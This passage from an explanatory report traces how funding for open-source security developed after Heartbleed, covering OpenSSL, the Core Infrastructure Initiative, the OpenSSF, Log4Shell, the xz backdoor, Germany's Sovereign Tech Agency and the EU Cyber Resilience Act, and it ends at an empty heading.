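Ericson, who works for the Foundation, sees a risk that serving paying customers could distract OpenSSL from providing security and privacy tools for everyone. Advance notice of flaws is the clearest example of this conflict, because OpenSSL had refused on principle to sell it, then reconsidered while looking for income. Customers who qualify get notice on the same terms as operating system vendors, generally seven days or less before publication, and OpenSSL expects them to help test the fix. Under the 2020 vote, cheaper support contracts and sponsorships did not qualify. OpenSSL's current *Security Policy* is looser, allowing notice to organisations with which the project has "a commercial relationship".

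Selling fixes for old versions also gives OpenSSL less financial reason to make upgrading easy, because customers will pay more to stay on a version that is hard to leave. There is no sign that OpenSSL has made upgrading difficult on purpose, and it publishes a guide to help people move.

However, much of the work the contracts pay for is available to everyone. Corporation staff write and review code in the free library, and users who keep up with supported releases get security fixes without paying. The Foundation can pay for work with no commercial application, which Ericson gives as a reason for having two organizations.

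Each body also has two elected advisory committees, one for business and one for technical matters. Arapov and Hudson (2025) list the members of the Corporation's two committees. Each committee has six seats, one each for academics, committers (people who can approve changes), operating system distributions, individuals, large businesses and small businesses. Only two of the twelve seats are meant for large businesses, but employees of Oracle, Red Hat, Cisco and Amazon hold six, because Oracle and Red Hat employees fill the committer and distribution seats. This gives large companies a strong voice in the committees' advice, whether or not they buy support, though the boards make the decisions.

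The contribution statistics record who made each change but not why, so they can't show how much customers influence the work. The jobs still waiting for money are more informative. In the October 2025 slides *State of the OpenSSL Community 3.6*, Ericson (2025) reported that the amount of code was increasing while tests and documentation lagged, but warned that the data should be taken with a grain of salt. The slides also list two upcoming projects under the Sovereign Tech Fund, a German government programme for open-source software. One would make some of the library's arithmetic take the same time whatever secret numbers it handles, so that an attacker couldn't learn them by timing it. The other is the backlog of GitHub issues, which the Foundation was turning to public money to work through eleven years after Heartbleed.

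## The Core Infrastructure Initiative beyond OpenSSL

OpenSSL was the first project the CII funded, but the Linux Foundation also wanted to use the fund to find and repair other neglected software before the next emergency. Most of the other recipients had no crisis like Heartbleed to attract volunteers and donations, so they are a better test of what pooled money can do by itself.

Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's executive director, raised the money by calling technology companies in April 2014 and asking each for $100,000 a year for three years. He said in Kerner's *Linux Foundation Aims to Prevent Next Heartbleed, Recruits Tech Giants* (2014) that every company he called wanted to help. Six of the backers (IBM, Cisco, VMware, Dell, Intel and NetApp) had a recent reason to help, since according to Ars Technica they had just had to warn their own customers about products that Heartbleed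 affected.

### Who paid and who decided

Reports of the fund's size differ mainly because they count different numbers of companies. Each pledge came to $300,000 over three years:

| Date | Companies | Companies × $300,000 | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014, without Qualcomm | 12 | $3.6 million | $3.6 million |
| April 2014, with Qualcomm | 13 | $3.9 million | At least $3.9 million |
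| May 2014 | 18 | $5.4 million | $5.4 million |
| June 2015 | 20 | $6.0 million | n/a |

The Linux Foundation's launch announcement, *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response* (2014), names 12 companies. A spokesperson gave CRN a matching total for *Heartbleed Prompts Open Source Donation From Cisco, Other Tech Giants*. Ars Technica's list includes a thirteenth, Qualcomm. In May, the Linux Foundation (2014) added Adobe, Bloomberg, HP, Huawei and Salesforce. Zemlin then put the total at $5.4 million in Kerner's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed* (2014), which adds up only if Qualcomm counts as the eighteenth member. The roughly $5.5 million in Kerner's *Linux Foundation's CII Continues to Fund Open-Source Security Efforts* (2015) is probably the same sum, rounded.

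With 18 members, the CII had $1.8 million a year to spend. Zemlin told MPR News that three years was a long commitment, "at least long term in technology scale" (*Tech giants pony up cash to help prevent another heartbleed*, 2014).

Each contributing company got a seat on the steering committee, which chose the projects. According to the launch announcement, leading open-source developers would also have seats. A month later, the Linux Foundation described the committee as made up of the funders and itself, with a separate advisory board to help choose projects. The board had seven unpaid members. Alan Cox and Ted Ts'o were Linux developers, and the others included Schneier, the law professor Eben Moglen and Matthew Green, who had co-founded the Open Crypto Audit Project, one of the first organisations to get a grant. By 2017 the board's members were also voting on proposals, according to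 Linux Magazine's *The Core Infrastructure Initiative Revisited*.

The CII sometimes set conditions on its funding, although Zemlin had told Ars Technica that there would be none. One condition was keeping the code in Git, a widely used system for recording changes. The CII also declined to disclose how much most projects received, so it is hard to judge whether the money was well spent.

### What other projects received

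The public record is much thinner for these projects than for OpenSSL:

| Recipient | CII money | Known dates | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Time Protocol (NTP) | Undisclosed; about 35 hours of one developer's work a month in 2016 | 2014 to 2016 | Still short of money when the support lapsed |
| NTPsec, a fork of NTP | Undisclosed | June 2015 to 2016 | Removed over half the code; later relied on other donors |
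| GnuPG | $60,000 | January 2015, renewed by June | Press coverage brought in €120,000 more |
| OpenSSH | Undisclosed | May 2014, renewed by June 2015 | No published measure of the effect |

NTP keeps computers' clocks in agreement, and Harlan Stenn was the only person maintaining its main software full-time. The CII named NTP in its first round of grants. But early the next year, Stenn was planning to look for regular work unless more money arrived by April, according to InformationWeek's *NTP's Fate Hinges On 'Father Time'*. Babcock (2015), in *NTP Needs Money*, reported that Stenn's organisation, the Network Time Foundation, had collected $4,104 from 72 donors by 19 March, many of them InformationWeek readers.

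The CII renewed its support for NTP at least twice, although some accounts suggest that it abandoned the project. Graves (2015), in *NTF's NTP Project gets support from Linux Foundation*, thanked it for one renewal in August 2015. Another, which Graves announced in May 2016 in *NTF's NTP Project and Linux Foundation/CII Update*, covered about 35 hours a month of Stenn's time and almost a day a week for Poul-Henning Kamp, who was writing a different time program. The money went to the two developers under contract, and none went to the Network Time Foundation for equipment or administration. Rashid (2016), in *Time is running out for NTP*, reported that by November the CII was paying for about a quarter of Stenn's hours and that Google had been unable to sponsor the project that year. The CII renewed funding for neither NTP nor NTPsec in 2017, according to Linux Magazine.

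NTPsec began as an attempt to rescue the original NTP project. According to NTPsec's own history, the US National Science Foundation paid for a team to help after a security researcher, Susan Sons, found that attackers were routinely using NTP servers to flood other computers with traffic. The team offered Stenn programmers and money, but he insisted on keeping the project's history in BitKeeper, which the team thought kept outside programmers away, and the talks failed. The team made its own version, and in June 2015 the CII began funding that too. Zemlin had said a year earlier that the fund would probably support competing projects, because open source was about choice.

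The fork left two projects looking for money instead of one. Linux Magazine's *NTPsec: The Wrong Fork for the Wrong Reasons* called it irresponsible at a time when NTP needed support, though its writer admitted being unqualified to judge the code. NTPsec did complete some of the technical work, deleting more than half of the old code and publishing version 1.0.0 in October 2017, with help from Mozilla and the Thiel Foundation.

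In 2017 the CII released security audits of NTP, NTPsec and Chrony, an independent alternative. It recommended Chrony, calling it the "clear winner" on security, as LWN reported in *A security review of three NTP implementations*. The CII thought Chrony's security mattered more to most users than its missing features. According to a comment under the LWN notice, apparently from someone at Mozilla, Mozilla paid for the NTP and NTPsec audits and the CII paid only for Chrony's. An audit before the first grants might have saved the CII some money, although many computers would still have been running the older software.

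Both recipients kept operating after their CII grants ended. The Network Time Foundation's revenue in 2016 was almost $212,000, up 10%, according to its *NTF Accomplishments 2016*. *NTF Accomplishments July - December 2025* (Barry, 2026) reports that the foundation gained two new grants and 388 individual members and donors in that period, but was still asking for money to finish a security feature. NTPsec (2026) describes itself as smaller and quieter than at its peak, with most of its original team still involved.

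GnuPG, which encrypts email and verifies that software packages are genuine, had a similar problem but better luck with publicity. Werner Koch maintained it largely alone. The CII committed $60,000 to his work in January 2015, and on 5 February the news organisation ProPublica reported that he was short of money. Within five days individuals had given €120,000. The Linux Foundation wrote that Facebook and Stripe were also offering support. The comparison with NTP's $4,104 is a little unfair, because that total was counted very soon after one of InformationWeek's articles, but the gap is still enormous for two projects that each depended on one person. Press coverage brings money to maintainers whose stories spread, but it is a poor guide to which software most needs repair.

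OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers securely, received an annual grant in the CII's first round of funding. The OpenBSD developers behind LibreSSL also make OpenSSH, so the CII was funding developers on both sides of the argument over replacing OpenSSL. The Linux Foundation (2015) confirmed that the steering committee had renewed the grants for OpenSSH, GnuPG, NTP and OpenSSL. OpenSSH and GnuPG have had no study like Walden's of OpenSSL, so crediting their grants with any particular improvement would be a guess.

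The CII also paid for tools that many projects could use. In June 2015 it gave $200,000 to Debian developers working on reproducible builds, which let anyone check that a finished program matches its published source code. Hanno Böck received $60,000 to continue fuzzing open-source software, work that had already exposed flaws in GnuPG and OpenSSL. The security company TrustInSoft got $192,000 to build a free tool that would find faults without raising false alarms, starting with OpenSSL. The three grants totaled $452,000, seven and a half times Koch's grant.

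This fits the CII's stated preferences. Nicko van Someren, who spoke for the CII in Linux Magazine's article, said it did pay for maintenance but preferred to fund work with long-term value over preserving the status quo. That is a sensible way to spend a temporary fund, but it suited Stenn's project badly because NTP needed someone working on it full time, year after year.

### Bash and the census of risky projects

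The CII missed its first chance to prevent an emergency. In September 2014, five months after it launched, researchers disclosed Shellshock, a flaw in bash, the program that interprets typed commands on most Linux computers. An attacker could use the flaw to take control of some machines over a network, and the first fix didn't work. When someone on a security mailing list asked how to get experts to look at neglected but important software, the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (2014) replied that the CII had a huge list of such projects and offered to add bash, which he didn't think was on it. By February 2015 Zemlin was naming bash among the projects the CII supported, but any help that reached bash's lead developer, Chet Ramey, came after the flaw had done its damage.

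A better list was the obvious remedy. The CII's census gathered data on several hundred open-source projects and gave each a risk score from 0 to 15. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, went through the method in *No more heartbleeds please* (2016). A project got points for:

- having no website (one point);
- publicly disclosed vulnerabilities since 2010, with the maximum of three points for four or more;
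- few recent contributors, so that a project with three in the past year still got four points;
- being written mainly in C or C++ (two points);
- exposure to a network, popularity on computers running Debian, and the number of other programs that depended on it.

Curl scored 9. It got three points for its disclosed vulnerabilities and two each for the language it was written in, its network exposure and the programs that relied on it. This total put it 73rd on a list of just over 400. Expat, procmail and unzip, all small and old, shared the top score of 13.

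Stenberg thought the scores mostly reflected the type of software and should have penalised signs of abandonment more heavily. None of curl's nine points came from a lack of people. He also objected to counting disclosed vulnerabilities as a risk, because closer scrutiny turns up more of them. OpenSSL, for example, would have scored at least seven points for its language, network exposure and past vulnerabilities, however well its team was working. Three of those points were for vulnerabilities counted since 2010, so no reform after Heartbleed could have removed them.

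The census also left projects out. Stenberg couldn't find c-ares or libssh2, two libraries that curl uses. Measuring popularity by Debian installations was also bound to miss some important code, since companies often build libraries into their products without installing them as Debian packages. None of the factors Stenberg listed measured whether anyone was being paid, which was the problem Zemlin had set out to solve, and the number of contributors is only a rough substitute.

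Even with a perfect list of at-risk projects, the CII would have had far too little money for them all. According to Linux Magazine, the first census identified more than 170 potentially at-risk projects. If the CII had divided $1.8 million a year equally among them, each would have received about $10,600.

Stenberg was still glad of the programme. Someone funded by the CII had sent him good bug reports and found security problems in curl, and the CII had also paid for a test suite for c-ares, which previously had none. These were small, specific jobs, and a maintainer could easily say what had changed.

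### The badge

The CII's other preventive measure, the Best Practices badge, cost much less per project. Maintainers who apply for the badge, which has 66 criteria, describe how they handle things like testing and vulnerability reports. OpenForum Europe, a Brussels think tank, wrote in 2015 that the badge would also let users see which projects had made security a priority. Any project can apply, so the CII didn't need to predict where the next Heartbleed would occur.

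Around the CII's third anniversary, more than 600 projects had signed up for its badge and more than 60, about one in ten, had met the requirements, according to Linux Magazine. The low share could mean that the criteria were demanding, or that many maintainers started the form but lacked the time to meet them. Van Someren said that even well-run projects often discovered things they should have been doing all along. This helps teams that have time to make the changes, but the badge doesn't fund the work, such as writing missing tests.

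Curl met every badge criterion by May 2016, when it was also among the 75 riskiest projects in the census. These results are compatible because the census mostly measured how much harm a flaw in curl could do, while the badge measured how carefully its developers worked. A funder looking for neglected projects would want both measures, and would start with projects that had a high risk score and no prospect of earning a badge. Stenberg, who joined the badge's mailing list to suggest changes, thought some of its questions "less than optimal".

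### From the CII to the OpenSSF

The first companies' three-year pledges ended in 2017. Van Someren said at about that time that the CII didn't have enough money for all the work it had to do. As OpenSSL's salaries and NTP's contracts ended, the CII had no income of its own to replace the pledges. Its shared budget depended on companies deciding again to pay for something they could use for free.

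In August 2020 the Linux Foundation combined the CII's work with the Open Source Security Coalition, which the code-hosting company GitHub had started a year earlier, to form the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The founders wanted one forum in place of several overlapping industry efforts. OpenSSF's scope extended beyond underfunded projects, with working groups on subjects such as security tools, developer training and vulnerability reporting.

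The CII's badge continued under the OpenSSF, and the Linux Foundation repeated the census with researchers at Harvard. The OpenSSF launched without the CII's central feature, a pool of equal annual pledges from which a committee paid maintainers' wages. That had been the useful part for a project like NTP. Checklists and working groups cost less to maintain, and companies can contribute their own engineers' time to them, which may be why they outlasted the grants.

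### Do funded projects have better security?

*O$$ Security* (Meyers, Brackett and Scott, 2024), written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, goes beyond individual stories by comparing many projects at once. It covers the 1,000 most popular packages in each of two large collections of open-source code, one for the Python programming language and one, called npm, for JavaScript. A program searched for signs that each project had general funding, meaning money not tied to a security task. It looked for six sources, including GitHub Sponsors, through which people and companies can pay developers, and Tidelift, which passes on payments from business users.

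For security they used the OpenSSF's Scorecard, an automated tool that checks whether a project follows recommended practices and combines the results into a score from 0 to 10. One check, still called "CII Best Practices", tests for the badge.

| Average Scorecard score | Python | npm |
|---|---|---|
| No funding found | 5.17 | 4.30 |
| Any funding | 5.58 | 4.26 |
| GitHub sponsorship of the organisation | 6.01 | 5.68 |
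| Open Collective (group fundraising) | 6.36 | 5.42 |
| Tidelift | 6.55 | 4.34 |

Funded Python projects scored 0.41 points higher than unfunded projects, a difference too large to attribute to chance. In npm there was no overall difference, although projects with organisational sponsorship or Open Collective money scored more than a point higher than unfunded ones.

The Python result depends almost entirely on projects with several funders. The 81 projects with two or more funders averaged about 6.5, while the 214 with only one averaged 5.25, barely above the unfunded projects. The npm figures by number of funders are harder to trust because they imply an average of about 4.5 for all funded projects, while the study's main comparison gives 4.26.

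Several funders might improve a project by paying for more of its developers' time, or a well-run project might attract more funders. Meyers and colleagues consider the second explanation at least as reasonable as the first. Their data come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether the money or the good practices came first.

Tidelift requires the projects it funds to have a security policy. On Scorecard's check for one, npm projects with Tidelift money scored 6.5 points higher than unfunded ones, but their overall average was hardly different. Paying for a particular practice can evidently produce it without changing much else. Scorecard can also miss real improvements. The Atlantic Council's *O$$ Security* (2024) points out that an audit might find and remove serious flaws without raising the score, and that a good policy may fail the check because its file has the wrong name.

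Tidelift separately followed 26 projects that it paid to improve their scores. Over 20 months, those scores rose while other projects' scores stayed level or fell, which makes it more likely that funding can lead to better practices. But 55% of the group were neutral about continuing the work without payment or unlikely to do so, so the practices may last only as long as the funding.

Unlike Walden's study of OpenSSL, the Atlantic Council study by Meyers and colleagues compared funded and unfunded projects, most of which never made the news. It found a much less dramatic difference. But the study is a weak test of the CII's approach because it recorded whether a project had funding but not how much. A developer who gets a few dollars a month from GitHub Sponsors counts as funded, just as one with a full-time salary would. Meyers and colleagues suggest separating cause from effect by tracking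 money and scores over time or, more ambitiously, by having a funder choose recipients at random.

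## Log4Shell, xz and whether later shocks brought lasting money

The next major open-source emergency came in December 2021, when the OpenSSF was 16 months old. The public learned of Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging library that ran inside a vast number of business programs. A little over two years later, an engineer found that a trusted contributor had planted a backdoor (a secret way in) in a compression tool called XZ Utils. Both incidents help to show whether the burst of money after Heartbleed was typical. Political scientists have studied such bursts since the 1970s, and their theories imply different things about how long the money should last.

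### What theories of attention predict

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why governments take up some problems and ignore others. In Kingdon's account, change needs a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood at the same time. A focusing event gets the problem recognised and opens a policy window, a short period in which advocates can win support. The window closes when attention moves on, when sympathetic officials leave or when people believe they have dealt with the problem. This implies that a funding plan written before a shock has a better chance than one written afterwards.

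Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event strictly, as something sudden, fairly rare and harmful (or suggestive of worse harm to come) that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. These events changed the policy agenda more when an organised group was ready to use them. Scientists and engineers pressed for new policies after earthquakes, whereas hurricanes had no comparable advocates. On this view, Log4Shell should have brought in more money than Heartbleed, because the OpenSSF already existed to ask for it.

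Anthony Downs was more pessimistic. His 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology* described an "issue-attention cycle". Experts know about a problem for years while the public ignores it. A dramatic event then causes alarm and enthusiasm for a solution, until people realise how much it would cost. Interest gradually declines and another issue takes over. People should therefore pledge money most readily during the alarm and become reluctant to pay once they see the cost. But Downs also thought that organisations founded during the enthusiastic stage often survive and keep doing some good.

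Downs expected this cycle for problems that don't hurt most people directly, that come from arrangements that benefit many people, and that aren't exciting enough to hold attention. Free software with unpaid maintainers meets all three conditions. But none of the three authors was writing about corporate pledges, so these predictions stretch their theories somewhat.

Public interest in OpenSSL rose and fell as Downs would expect. In slides from October 2025, Ericson charted relative interest in OpenSSL over time and called Heartbleed "a huge, but momentary blip". Ericson highlighted November 2022, the month in which OpenSSL fixed two High-severity overflows, on another slide and noted on the next that vulnerabilities put OpenSSL in the news.

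The number of people working on the library followed a different course. In the February 2026 talk, Ericson said that about five people a month had contributed before Heartbleed, and that years could pass without anyone new joining. The number of newcomers has kept rising since, long after the public lost interest, so headlines are a poor measure of how much help a project is getting. The rise began slightly before Heartbleed, and Ericson hasn't worked out why.

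### How Log4Shell worked

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record events, such as failed logins. One feature treated certain text inside a message as an instruction to look something up. If the text contained an address in the right format, Log4j would contact that address and could load and run code from it. An attacker therefore only had to get a program to record one line of text, for instance by entering it as a user name. Players of the game Minecraft could attack a server by typing the line into its chat.

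Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts Log4j, received a private report of the Log4Shell flaw in late November 2021 and released a fix in December. The flaw was more dangerous than Heartbleed in one respect, because it could let an attacker control a machine rather than just read its memory.

Log4Shell was also harder to clean up, because Log4j usually sits inside other programs and the companies running them often don't know it is there. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported in 2025 that the average piece of software contains 180 open-source packages. Nearly four years after the disclosure, the flawed version still made up 13% of Log4j downloads. More money for Log4j's maintainers could not have solved this, because they were already giving the corrected version away.

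### A $150 million plan

The White House's National Security Council held a meeting on open-source security on 13 January 2022, about five weeks after the disclosure of Log4Shell. In May the Linux Foundation and the OpenSSF held a second meeting in Washington, attended by government officials and more than 90 executives from 37 companies. *The Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan* (OpenSSF, 2022), released at that meeting, set out ten initiatives costing $68.4 million in the first year and $79.5 million in the second.

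The often-quoted total of $150 million was a rough estimate. The plan allowed a margin of error of perhaps 50% in either direction, so the cost could have been anywhere from about $74 million to $222 million. Its summary table also left out $10 million in one-time spending on digital signatures and gave no second-year cost for work on software bills of materials (lists of the components in a program).

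Outside code reviews were the largest item. The OpenSSF wanted security firms to examine 50 important projects in the first year for $11 million and 200 a year after that for $42 million, or a little over $200,000 each. Another initiative would have trained 30 to 40 experts and sent two or three to help maintainers in each emergency. This might have helped Log4j's volunteers in December 2021.

None of the ten initiatives was a programme to pay existing maintainers salaries, which Marquess had asked for in 2014. Brian Behlendorf, then head of the OpenSSF, defended this choice in TechTarget's *OpenSSF GM talks funding, legal software supply chain issues* (2023). He argued that most open-source development comes from people whose jobs indirectly require it, and that the real shortage is of security services that nobody has a personal reason to provide. His argument fits many large projects well,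 but it is less convincing for a library with a few volunteers, who need time to act on an outside reviewer's findings.

Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware together pledged more than $30 million, according to the Linux Foundation (2022). This was several times what the CII's members had promised after Heartbleed, as Birkland's theory would suggest, but only about a fifth of what the plan required.

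### How much of the money arrived

Behlendorf told TechTarget in early 2023 that the $30 million had been pledges, not cash. The OpenSSF hadn't reached its $150 million goal, which he now described as a "true north" drawn up in about three weeks. He had hoped new funders such as insurance companies would join, but those discussions were slow. With the economy weakening, his immediate concern was keeping the resources the OpenSSF already had.

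Other OpenSSF accounts give a similar impression in gentler language. At the end of 2022, Behlendorf wrote that the community had acted on the plan and would continue to do so. The OpenSSF's *Secure Open Source Software Vision Brief 2023* (2023) acknowledged "headwinds" in carrying it out. The brief lists many achievements but gives no total for spending on the plan.

Aeva Black, who ran open-source security at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for two years, told Cybersecurity Dive that the companies' commitments had "not materialized at the amount promised". Cybersecurity Dive reported that the pledges covered services, infrastructure and personnel. This made it easier for companies to fall short, because a company can move its own engineers to other work without cancelling a payment or announcing anything.

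Black said that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several of the companies began moving developers from open-source security to AI tools, and most of the Microsoft specialists Black had worked with ended up on AI teams. Microsoft didn't dispute this account but said it remained deeply involved in open source. Google said it still invested substantial resources. David Nalley of Amazon Web Services (AWS) said Amazon was investing more than it had just after Log4Shell, though some of its investments had disappointed.

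The plan was particularly vulnerable to a shift in attention because it would have been slow to start. It estimated that hiring would take three to six months, possibly nine, and warned that the first "year" might last 12 to 18 months. ChatGPT appeared less than seven months after the plan was published. Kingdon would probably blame the lack of a finished plan when the window opened, and Downs the arrival of a more exciting subject. Behlendorf blamed the economy, which fits the timing just as well, so the shortfall doesn't show which theory is right.

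Some of the planned work did get done. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which published the 2019 audit of OpenSSL, gives figures for code reviews in OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). Most of the other outcomes in this table come from the OpenSSF's 2023 brief, and the one for rewriting software comes from Nalley:

| Initiative | Planned cost, two years | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
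| Outside code reviews | $53 million | OSTIF arranged reviews of 49 projects in 2025 |
| Digital signatures | $17 million | Free signing service in general use from October 2022, with over 17,000 projects by 2023 |
| Developer training | $8 million | 20,019 enrolments by August 2023 |
| Rewriting software in safer languages | $7.5 million | Many packages that Amazon helped rewrite found few users |
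| Risk dashboard | $7.4 million | Prototype by 2023 |
| Emergency response team | $5.75 million | Still a proposal in 2023 |

These results aren't all due to the plan, since some of the work had started earlier or had other funders. The code reviews suggest that a funding shortfall need not reduce the work by the same proportion. OSTIF's programme reviewed 49 projects in 2025, far short of the plan's 200, but it cost $2.8 million, or about $57,000 per project, roughly a quarter of what the plan had budgeted for each. OSTIF may have done smaller reviews, or the plan's estimate may have been too high.

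The best evidence on Log4j is testimony from one of its funders. Adriana Groh runs Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays for work on open-source software. In *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog für die Öffentliche Anhörung “Open Source”*, Groh (2024) told a committee of the German parliament that Log4j's security became good enough to minimise the risk of another Log4Shell only two years after the incident, with the agency's money. Groh said no other institution had been able to provide the resources until then. Groh had an obvious interest in telling legislators this, and Log4j has had no independent before-and-after study like Walden's of OpenSSL. But the claim is plausible, given that the audits the OpenSSF chose to mention in its 2023 brief include one of slf4j, another Java logging tool, and none of Log4j.

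If Groh is right, the response to Log4Shell was almost the opposite of the response to Heartbleed. In 2014, companies quickly helped OpenSSL, the project with the bug. After Log4Shell, they promised much more money for open source in general, but help for Log4j itself came two years later, from a foreign government programme.

### The xz backdoor

XZ Utils compresses files on most Linux computers. Its developer, Lasse Collin, maintained it largely alone and without pay. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes. The next year, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over control. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ Utils was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the right to publish releases. Many investigators think the complaining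 accounts and Jia Tan were part of the same operation, but nobody has publicly established who was behind it.

In February and March 2024 Jia Tan published two versions of XZ Utils containing a backdoor. On some Linux systems the remote login program, OpenSSH, indirectly loads part of XZ Utils, so anyone with the right secret key could have run commands on those machines without logging in. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should, traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March. By then the bad versions had mostly reached test editions of Linux, not the stable ones that companies run on their servers.

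A salary might have removed the weakness that the attacker exploited. If Collin had been paid for his time, or had a paid colleague whose identity an employer had checked, he would have had less reason to depend on a stranger. In his replies to the mailing list, he said he had too little time and energy, which put him in much the same position as the maintainers the CII had tried to help.

Money alone could also have gone to the wrong person, because by 2023 a funder looking for XZ Utils' most active developer might well have chosen Jia Tan, the attacker. The project's immediate problem was no longer a shortage of labour, since Jia Tan was supplying plenty for free. Well-funded projects also welcome skilled volunteers, and a patient attacker can pass ordinary reviews for years before doing anything harmful. OpenSSL's rule of two approvals makes this harder, but only if both reviewers are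 honest and have time to study unusual files.

The safeguards that earlier funders had paid for would not necessarily have helped. Jia Tan disguised the harmful code as test data and put the script that activated it in the release archive but not in the public repository. Debian's reproducible builds, which the CII had supported, could not expose this because Debian built from the contaminated archive. Google's free fuzzing service tested XZ Utils, but in 2023 Jia Tan persuaded its operators to turn off a feature in those tests, apparently to avoid detection. Routinely comparing each release with the public repository would have had a better chance of catching the script. Arnaud Le Hors of IBM told Cybersecurity Dive that an OpenSSF framework for recording how software is built would help with this kind of problem.

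Government attention after Log4Shell helped with the response to xz. Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser, said the agency had spent the years in between connecting developers with incident responders, and that this helped in 2024. CISA later lost Cable, Black and other specialists, and budget cuts under President Trump essentially ended its open-source work, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The agency says it remains focused on the subject. In Kingdon's theory, staff departures like these close a policy window.

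It is hard to attribute any particular funding to xz. The US government pledged $11 million for open-source security in August 2024, little more than four months after Freund's discovery, but Black said in 2025 that it wasn't keeping the promise. By the end of 2024, Groh's agency had a fellowship that pays individual maintainers, which is close to what Collin had lacked. The OpenSSF increased grants to its own technical projects from $100,000 in 2024 to $663,248 in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2025). None of these programmes specifically targeted XZ Utils, and each may have had other causes.

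### Money that returns each year

Alpha-Omega makes grants every year, whether or not there has been a disaster, though it began partly because of one. The OpenSSF announced it in February 2022, weeks after the White House meeting, with $5 million from Google and Microsoft. It is a good example of the surviving organisations that Downs described.

Alpha-Omega's "Alpha" grants pay for security staff at foundations that run major projects, such as the Python Software Foundation and the Eclipse Foundation. "Omega" was a plan to scan 10,000 projects for flaws and fix them in bulk. Behlendorf hoped that the foundations would see the value of a security team and eventually pay for it themselves, which would make Alpha-Omega's money a form of bridge funding. Alpha-Omega's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) said that all the fund's grant recipients had established a sustainable culture of security, but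 a better test is whether they keep those staff once the grants stop.

Alpha-Omega raised $7.5 million in 2022 but granted only about $2 million that year, leaving a reserve for later years. Alpha-Omega says it gave over $2.8 million to eight organisations in 2023, an average of about $350,000 each. Its continuing backers then were Google, AWS and Microsoft. Each uses enough shared software to gain from paying for it alone, but the fund depends on these three companies' plans.

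Germany's programme is larger and originated before Log4Shell became public, when the governing coalition wrote support for open source into its November 2021 agreement. Parliament approved the first money in May 2022, and the Sovereign Tech Fund opened its first funding round that October. The fund became part of the new Sovereign Tech Agency in 2024. Kingdon's theory fits this sequence well, because the politicians had already committed themselves before Log4Shell became a vivid example of the problem.

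The two programmes have grown steadily:

| Year | Alpha-Omega grants | Sovereign Tech budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $2 million |  |
| 2023 | Over $2.8 million | €11.5 million |
| 2024 |  | €17 million |
| 2025 | $5.8 million | About €19 million |

The German figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website. The 2025 figure is from heise online's *Budget 2025*, which reported a decision by parliament's budget committee, not the final budget. The committee raised the government's proposed €15 million for the fund by almost €3.4 million and added €590,000 for a programme that fixes security flaws. The €29 million also reported in the press covers a wider set of spending. For 2026, heise online's *Bundestag Approves 4.47 Billion Euros for Digital Ministry in 2026* gives about €222.4 million for a group of programmes that includes digital sovereignty,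 so it doesn't show the agency's share. Alpha-Omega's 2025 figure is the OpenSSF's total investment in 14 critical projects, which probably consists of Alpha-Omega's grants.

Public money has lasted so far. The German programme survived the collapse of the country's coalition government in November 2024. *The Sovereign Tech Fund*, by Groh and Krakenbürger, reports that the programme had by then invested over €23.5 million in more than 60 technologies. That is an average of almost €400,000 per technology, more than six times the CII's $60,000 grant to GnuPG even before converting the currency.

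The agency still has to turn most applicants away. heise online's *More than funding* reports 500 applications totalling €114 million, nearly five times what the fund had then made available. Parliament must also approve the agency's budget every year, and a government looking for savings could cut it.

Money for outside audits has grown more modestly. OSTIF raised $1.75 million in 2023 (OSTIF, 2023), and the 2025 programme was worth $2.8 million. With ten funders, that programme is less exposed to one company's change of strategy than a fund with three.

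### Legal duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is a stronger measure than grants. It entered into force in December 2024 and makes manufacturers responsible for the security of digital products they sell in the EU, including any open-source components. The Commission's president announced plans for the law in September 2021, so it too was under way before Log4Shell.

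Manufacturers must take care when choosing components, keep a software bill of materials and generally provide security fixes for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. If they find a flaw in an open-source component, they must tell its maintainer and share any fix they write. Serious violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law set September 2026 as the start date for reporting actively exploited flaws, and December 2027 for most other duties.

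Foundations and other organisations that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use have lighter duties under the Act, which calls them open-source software stewards. They must have a written cybersecurity policy, cooperate with regulators and report certain flaws and incidents, but regulators can't fine them. The Act places no such duties on someone like Collin who shares code as an unpaid hobby.

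An earlier draft had alarmed many open-source developers. Behlendorf complained to TechTarget in 2023 that it would impose duties on people merely for publishing code and require expensive independent audits of the most critical projects. The final law puts most of the burden on companies that sell products.

The threat of fines changes firms' incentives more than publicity does. In the invented example of ten firms sharing a library, each firm did better by contributing nothing. A firm that risks a large fine for neglecting the library has a reason to pay for its upkeep, even after people forget the last disaster. Companies may also buy more support contracts, because they need fixes for at least as long as the law requires. That should benefit OpenSSL, which already sells such contracts.

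But the Act doesn't require anyone to pay a maintainer. A manufacturer could instead hire its own compliance staff, switch to a commercial product or send volunteers long questionnaires. So far there is more evidence of interest in the law than of payments to maintainers. The OpenSSF says maintainers have many questions about the law, and more than 5,700 people had enrolled in its free course on it by the end of 2025. The effect on maintainers' income won't be clear until the main duties have applied for some time.

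### The three incidents compared

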